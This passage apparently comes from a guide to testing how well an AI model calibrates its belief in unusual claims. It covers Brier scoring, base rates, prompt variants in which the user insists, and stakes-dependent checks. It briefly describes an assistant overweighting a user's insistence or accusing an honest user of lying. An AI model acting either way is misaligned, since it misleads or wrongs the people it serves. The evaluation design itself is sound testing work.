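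The assistant should give a probability for each claim. The developer can then score each answer by squaring the difference between the probability and 1 if the claim is true, or 0 if it is false. The average of these squares is the Brier score, and a lower score is better. The table compares four imaginary assistants on 100 true and 100 false claims. The last assistant gives a probability of 80% to 80 of the true claims and 20 of the false ones, and 20% to all the others.

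| Assistant | Score on true claims | Score on false claims | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes everything | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Believes nothing | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always says 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Can partly tell them apart | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The first two assistants each get a perfect score on one set but do worse overall than one that is noncommittal about every claim. The developer should also report false acceptances and false denials separately, because they do different kinds of harm and an average can hide a high rate of either.

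The last assistant is well calibrated on this test, since 80 of the 100 claims it rated 80% likely are true. It would not be well calibrated where true claims are rarer. If only one strange claim in 100 were true, only about 4% of the claims it rated 80% likely would be true. The developer therefore has to tell the assistant what share of the test claims are true, or run a second test with a realistic mix of true and false claims. Otherwise the test could penalise an assistant for doubts that would be justified in ordinary use.

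Each claim should appear in several versions. In one, a user asks about it neutrally. In another, he says he is sure of it, and in a third he adds that nobody would make such a thing up. If the added sentence greatly raises the probability the assistant assigns to the claim, it is giving the reverse-plausibility argument too much weight. Other versions can repeat the claim over many turns, or let the assistant search the web to test whether it searches when it should.

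The developer should test the assistant's actions separately, by attaching the same claim to a harmless request, an expensive one and a dangerous one, and checking whether the assistant asks for more evidence as the stakes rise. People should also read the replies, because an assistant can estimate every probability correctly and still accuse an honest user of lying.

The test has to be fairly large. If an assistant accepts 80 of 100 true claims, the margin of error on that rate is about eight percentage points either way, so a five-point lead over another assistant could easily be luck.
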